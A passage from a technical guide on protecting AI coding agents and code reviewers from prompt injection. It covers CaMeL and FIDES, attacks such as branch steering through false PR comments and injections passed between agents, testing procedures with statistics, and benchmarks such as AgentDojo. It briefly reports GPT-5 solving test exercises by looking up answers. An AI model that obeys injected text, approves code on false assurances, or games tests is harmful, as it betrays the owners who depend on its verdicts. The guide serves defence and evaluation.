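address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the customer's address", tickets, EmailAddress)
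send_email(address, "The search box works again.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line.

1. It calls the help desk and stores the result in `tickets`. It records where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. It gives the tickets to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. An injected instruction could make it return the attacker's address, but it can't add a tool call. The interpreter marks `address` as coming from a ticket.
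3. Before sending the email, it runs the owner's policy for that tool. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses the call.

The policy stops the attacker but also blocks the owner's legitimate request. The owner could relax the policy to accept an address the help desk has verified, while still rejecting one from the body of a ticket. CaMeL's guarantee also depends on trustworthy tool descriptions, so it doesn't cover a malicious server that writes its own tool descriptions.

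The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), three agents each used CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, another summarised them and the third sent the summary to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the database became part of the summary. The third agent received the summary as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

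Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows the attack success rate for each model across 949 test cases adapted from AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
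| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros alone are weak evidence that multi-CaMeL works, because the attacks weren't adaptive and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. A better reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that its interpreter keeps tool output away from the planning models. The researchers left CaMeL's data policies off, so the test covered only attempts to change the plan.

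Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models cope better with planning in advance.

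Data policies further reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Many failures came from bad plans that a stronger model might have avoided. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, and it can have the model repair a plan that breaks them. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for these tasks. The rest depend on facts known only while the plan runs, so CaMeL still has to check them.

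### Tracking labels while the agent works

CaMeL's plan has to cover every case before the agent has read anything. FIDES, a system from Microsoft described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model choose one action at a time and controls what each action may use. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and checking them before the data goes anywhere. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter labels:

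$$\text{readers}(x,y)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(x,y)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

If Ana and Ben may read a ticket, and Ben and Chloe may read a sales report, only Ben may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the summary.

An agent that reads untrusted text directly has a problem under these rules, because everything it does next may depend on that text. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Before an important tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the owner's policies.

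With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policies. None succeeded against either once the policies were on. Under those policies, FIDES usually completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, as the table shows for tests without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, policies off | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
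| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with policies on, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. The security result depends on correct labels, and Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks targeted. An owner doesn't have a list of the fields that attacks will target, and may trust one that an attacker can write to.

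Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. A coding agent that has to follow a contribution guide would have the same problem unless the owner marked the guide as trusted.

Google has published code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has published code for FIDES, so an owner can try both. Their running costs may differ a lot. In tests on agents that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

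### Why these systems can't protect the verdict

These systems can stop a misled reviewer from publishing a secret or starting another project's pipeline. They can't ensure that its verdict is correct. Consider a CaMeL plan for reviewing a PR:

```python
flawed = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does this change add a security flaw?", diff, bool)
if flawed:
    request_changes(pr)
else:
    approve(pr)
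```

An attacker can't add an action to this plan, but can change the quarantined model's answer with a comment that falsely says another service checks the shopper's text. The interpreter will then follow the plan and approve the PR.

Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. In one of their tests, the agent's plan included closing any cookie notice it found. The agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice and went to the attacker's site. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for the office tasks, so an attacker had many more choices to influence.

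FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer even if it comes from untrusted text, because the answer is too short to carry an instruction. That is reasonable when the question is whether an email contains a meeting request, but in code review an attacker needs only a "yes" to get a change approved.

If the owner forbids approvals that depend on untrusted text, the AI reviewer can never approve a stranger's PR, because its verdict always depends on the stranger's code. A person would then have to approve every such PR. If the owner allows these approvals, neither CaMeL nor FIDES provides a way to distinguish a justified approval from one caused by a false assurance.

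A merge should require more than an AI approval. Tests and static analysis can block some flawed changes regardless of what the author claims, but they cover only the problems someone has written a test or rule for. OWASP advises against substituting AI approval for human review.

### Relying on several AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI systems should replace most human review because coding agents produce more changes than people can read carefully. People then approve code that looks right and passes its tests, so their review slows the project without giving real assurance. The paper proposes that several independent AI reviewers agree before a merge, and that people review high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

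The concern about tired reviewers is reasonable, and the study of permission requests gives it some support, although approving a command is a different task from reviewing code. But adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, independently of one another. All three will miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a persuasive description fools all three in 20% of cases and has no effect in the rest. The chance that they all miss a flaw becomes

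$$0.2+0.8\times0.1^3\approx 0.201$$

Reviewers that read the same description share a source of error. In a hypothetical case where that error hides 20% of the flaws, a hundred reviewers would still miss them. Monperrus acknowledges that related models may have the same blind spots and that prompt injection has no full solution.

Foerster and colleagues tested a second model to check their screen-operating agent. The second model had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate actions. It missed an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels, even when they set it to favour security heavily. Adding this check to their version of CaMeL raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. The test did not involve code review, but it shows that checking with a second model can fail when both models receive the same manipulated material.

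Reviewers are more independent if they come from different developers and read different inputs. At least one should see neither the comments nor the PR metadata. If every reviewer has to approve a change, an attacker must mislead all of them, whereas a system that reports only findings that several reviewers agree on may discard a warning from the one that wasn't fooled. Requiring unanimous approval will produce more false alarms, and an attacker with copies of all the reviewers can still test attacks on the whole group beforehand.

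For small changes by known contributors, several such reviewers plus tests and static analysis may be enough, especially if the alternative is a person who barely reads the code. Monperrus also counts dependency updates as routine, but that is risky, since a project that updated to the unauthorised Cline release would have run the attacker's script.

A person should still approve dependency updates, changes from strangers and changes to sensitive code such as logins, payments, workflows and instruction files. GitHub's CODEOWNERS file lets a team require particular people to review chosen files, and administrators can stop Copilot from approving changes to those files. Strangers' pull requests can change any file, so the team also needs a rule that AI approvals don't count when the author is not a known contributor.

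## Testing a reviewer before relying on it

Before the web shop lets an AI approval count towards a merge, its owner should find out how often the reviewer passes flawed code, and how much more often it does so when the contributor lies. Published benchmarks can help the owner choose between products, but they use other people's code, prompts and permissions, so the owner also needs to test the shop's own setup.

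### A test procedure

The owner should run the test on a private copy of the repository, with fake passwords in place of real ones.

1. Define the failure that matters. For the shop's reviewer, it is approving a PR with an exploitable flaw. For the coding agent, it might be sending out a fake password. Each failure needs its own test, because a model that never leaks a password may still believe a false comment.
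2. Collect vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code, starting with the project's past security fixes. Each pair needs an exploit that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the fixed one.
3. Run the reviewer on both versions, with and without hostile text. Use injected instructions and false assurances, and try every route in the inventory.
4. When measuring the attack's effect, count only the flaws that the reviewer found in the clean run, without hostile text.
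5. Repeat every run, including the clean ones, because a model can give different verdicts on the same code.
6. Test the whole harness, with its real trigger, prompt, tools, permissions and filters. Check what happened on GitHub as well as what the model wrote.
7. Add an adaptive tester, a person or program that reads each rejection and revises the attack. Set the number of attempts in advance, and check that the exploit still works on any code the reviewer approves.

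The four kinds of run measure different things.

| | Without hostile text | With hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Whether the reviewer can find the flaw | Whether the text hides the flaw |
| Fixed version | How often the reviewer raises a false alarm | Whether the text causes more false alarms or disrupts the review |

Finding usable pairs takes work. Gong and colleagues started with a database of 11,873 known vulnerabilities, but only 324 passed their checks, which included building and testing both versions. A small project may have few security fixes of its own and need to use cases from similar projects.

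Old vulnerabilities also have published fixes, which a model may find during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 solved three hacking exercises by looking up the answers online. The owner should block such searches during the test and hide the part of the project's history that contains the fix. The model may still remember a well-known flaw from its training, so the test should include a few new flaws written for the test.

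A rejection doesn't always mean that the reviewer found the flaw, so Melo and colleagues also measured how often a reviewer gave the security problem as its reason. GPT-5.5 did so over 80% of the time for SQL injection but only 20% for use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. Some reviews described the memory bug correctly without mentioning the security risk, which may be good enough. Rejecting code over a spelling mistake is not enough, because the attacker can correct the spelling and try again.

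### Whether a difference could be chance

Suppose the shop tests 100 vulnerable changes with and without a false description.

| | Found with the description | Missed with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Found without it | 52 | 8 |
| Missed without it | 2 | 38 |

The attack hid 8 of the 60 flaws that the reviewer had found in the clean run, a success rate of 13%. With the description, the reviewer missed 46 flaws, including 38 that it had also missed without it. The reviewer's overall miss rate with the description is a better guide than the attack's success rate to whether the owner should rely on the reviewer.

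McNemar's exact test, a version of the test Thornton used on code comments, looks only at the ten results that changed. If the description had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}}=2\times\frac{1+10+45}{1024}\approx 0.11$$

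This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't show that the description had an effect, but ten changes are too few to show that it was harmless. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 16 to 4 and *p* would be about 0.01.

Gong and colleagues got a similar result when they let an attacker who could already revise the code also rewrite the PR description. The attack succeeded in 17 new cases but failed in 9 where it had worked before. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, which they adjusted to 0.34 for multiple comparisons.

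Random variation can also make an attack look more successful than it was. The shop selected its 60 flaws because the reviewer found them once, but the reviewer might miss some of them the next time even without hostile text. Claude Code similarly reversed some of its approvals when Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews. A second clean run shows how many such misses to expect. If the reviewer newly misses six flaws in that run, the false description may account for only about two of the eight misses.

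Repeated runs don't replace new cases, because running the reviewer five times on each of 20 flaws gives 100 reviews of only 20 flaws. For McNemar's test, the owner should combine the repeats into one result per flaw, such as the majority verdict.

### When no attack succeeds

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

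$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

When no attack succeeds in a test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest success rate compatible with that result. The browser test of Claude Opus 5 reported by The Decoder had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. The same calculation works for false alarms. Each reviewer that Gong and colleagues tested accepted all 33 genuine fixes, but 33 cases are too few to rule out a false rejection rate as high as 9%.

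The bound assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. It says nothing about a better attack that nobody has tried.

### Why attempts are not independent

By the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, an attack with a 1% chance of success each time has a much better chance over 100 independent attempts:

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Adaptive attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each failure. The attacker writes the tenth description to address the reviewer's objections to the first nine, so it may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

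Repetition can also help an attacker less than the formula predicts, because some targets are harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on 100 code changes succeed 1% of the time on average. If every change has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, about 63 of them will get through within 100 attempts. But if one change always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, and repetition won't help the attacker.

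The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan that differ from the formula in this way.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

An owner can't reliably calculate the risk over 100 attempts from a single-attempt rate. It is better to test with as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and to record which cases the attacker broke and how many attempts each took.

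### AgentDojo

Researchers have tested many proposed defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing agents that use tools. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker can put text in that file to make the agent send money elsewhere.

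Afterwards, ordinary code checks what the agent did, for example by looking at the simulated bank account. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. AgentDojo reports three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted
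- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached

The table shows some of the original results.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |

Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks. A weak model may try to follow an injected instruction but fail to carry it out. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which helps separate inability from resistance.

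AgentDojo's 629 security cases each pair one of 97 user tasks with one of 27 attacker goals. Cases that share a task or a goal aren't independent, so zero successful attacks in 629 cases would be weaker evidence than the 3-divided-by-*n* rule suggests.

The 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models because the main attack was a fixed message claiming to come from the user, which newer models often resist. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding the classifier PIGuard reduced that rate to zero but also cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated by AutoDojo then got past the classifier in 8.2% of cases.

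The gap can be much larger. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while a new one that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for this model succeeded in 81%. They developed it on some of the workspace tasks and measured it on others. It also worked in the other three settings. A shop's adaptive tester should likewise set some cases aside to check whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it.

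AgentDojo also has design problems. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the injected text sometimes replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent can fail the task even if it ignores the attack. Most tasks are also short, averaging about three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). The original version has no coding tasks. CAISI fixed some bugs and added an attack that tries to make the agent download and run a program, but a score on the original version is very weak evidence of how well an agent resists attacks during code review.

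### Benchmarks for coding agents

Several newer benchmarks test coding agents. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) introduced the AIShellJack tests, which run attacks against Copilot and Cursor instead of a bare model. But the set of attacks is fixed, and the published results are for models from 2025.

IssueTrojanBench (Singh, Yang and Chen, July 2026) puts attacks in the issues that developers ask agents to fix. Vaughan (2026) reports in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* that 66.5% of 4,176 attempts got past every safeguard in Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Vaughan adds that the researchers made all 696 attack variants from six original issues in two Python projects. The large number of attempts makes the result precise for those issues, but it shows much less about other projects.

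Attack success also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. Vaughan (2026) reports that in CIPR, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, the attack success rate varied 4.5-fold with the type of task, even when the model, repository and attack stayed the same. An owner should therefore test each type of task the agent will do.

The UK government's *CodeIPI* hides instructions in the material for a bug-fixing task. It measures whether the agent resists them, whether it still fixes the bug and how often it raises false alarms. Together, these measures show whether an agent stays safe by refusing to work. AgentDyn includes GitHub tasks and, according to *StepGuard* (2026), some helpful instructions from third parties. Those instructions make it useful for testing coding agents, which must follow a project's contribution guide while ignoring an attacker's instructions.

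A Gray Swan contest tested 13 models as coding agents, tool users and computer users. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to cause harm and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. These rates are low partly because they count participants' failed experiments as attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once.

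Attacks that broke the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An owner testing a cheap model can therefore start with attacks that have worked on a more robust one. More capable models weren't always more robust, which *INFUSE* (2026) also found in tests of 19 models on longer tasks.

### Benchmarks for reviewers

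SEVRA-BENCH, Melo and colleagues' test of persuasive PR descriptions, has no adaptive attacker and shows the reviewer each PR only once. The researchers used their own harness and published no results for products such as Claude Code or Copilot, although the benchmark can run them.

AFCRA-Bench, which Gong and colleagues built for their code-changing attacks, comes closer to the procedure above because it includes fixed code, exploits and an adaptive attacker. The full code-changing attack against Sonnet 5 cost $421, or less than $3 for each of the 159 cases, so adaptive testing doesn't have to be expensive.

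The benchmark ran each attack only once per case, so the results don't show how much the outcome would vary between runs. Almost half the cases are Node projects, while only seven are in Python and one is in Ruby. A team with a Python codebase would need many more Python cases before it could draw conclusions about its own reviewer.

### How published numbers mislead

Passing a fixed set of attacks shows only that a system resists those attacks. Even a test with many attempts can be too favourable. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that none of its adaptive attacks succeeded, regardless of the number of attempts, but the researchers gave the defence an ideal policy for each task. An owner would have to write those policies and could make mistakes.

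A test that includes no fixed code can't measure false alarms. A reviewer that rejected every PR would score 100% on SEVRA-BENCH, because all its PRs are malicious. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost this way under neutral framing in the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

Pooled averages can hide high success rates in the cases that matter most. The attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded 48% of the time overall but 92% in the Slack setting. CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Running the program was among the easier goals, so the average understated the risk of one of the most serious harms. An owner should ask for results by type of flaw and type of harm.

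A model's result in one harness may not hold in another, as the figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. *QueryIPI* (2025) ran most of its tests on simulated versions of Cursor, Copilot and other coding agents, built from their system prompts and tool definitions, because the real products were hard to automate. The researchers also tried their attacks on the real products, an important check because a simulation may lack a product's filters and confirmation requests.

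### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. Even a tool's name can change the result. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding threatening words to tool names, without changing what the tools did, shifted attack success rates on two benchmarks, MCPTox and ASB. On AgentDojo, the added words had little effect on attack success but may have changed how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

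The table suggests what to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The whole procedure, including the adaptive test |
| New prompt or instruction file | All four kinds of run, because a stricter prompt may only produce more false alarms |
| New tool, context server or document store | Tests with hostile text from the new source |
| Wider permissions | Tests for unauthorised actions, using the new access |
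| New filter or change to the harness | Tests that a refusal, timeout or incomplete review still blocks approval |
| No known change | A small set of cases at regular intervals |

Regular testing is necessary because a vendor can change a hosted reviewer without the owner doing anything. For example, when GitHub began reading Copilot's instructions from the head branch, contributors gained a new way to influence reviews, even if the model stayed the same.

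If the owner keeps adjusting the prompt until the reviewer passes the same cases, the score will improve more than the reviewer does. The owner should therefore save some cases for the final check and replace them once they have influenced the prompt. The owner should also turn any real attack or missed vulnerability into a test case, along with the fixed version of the code.
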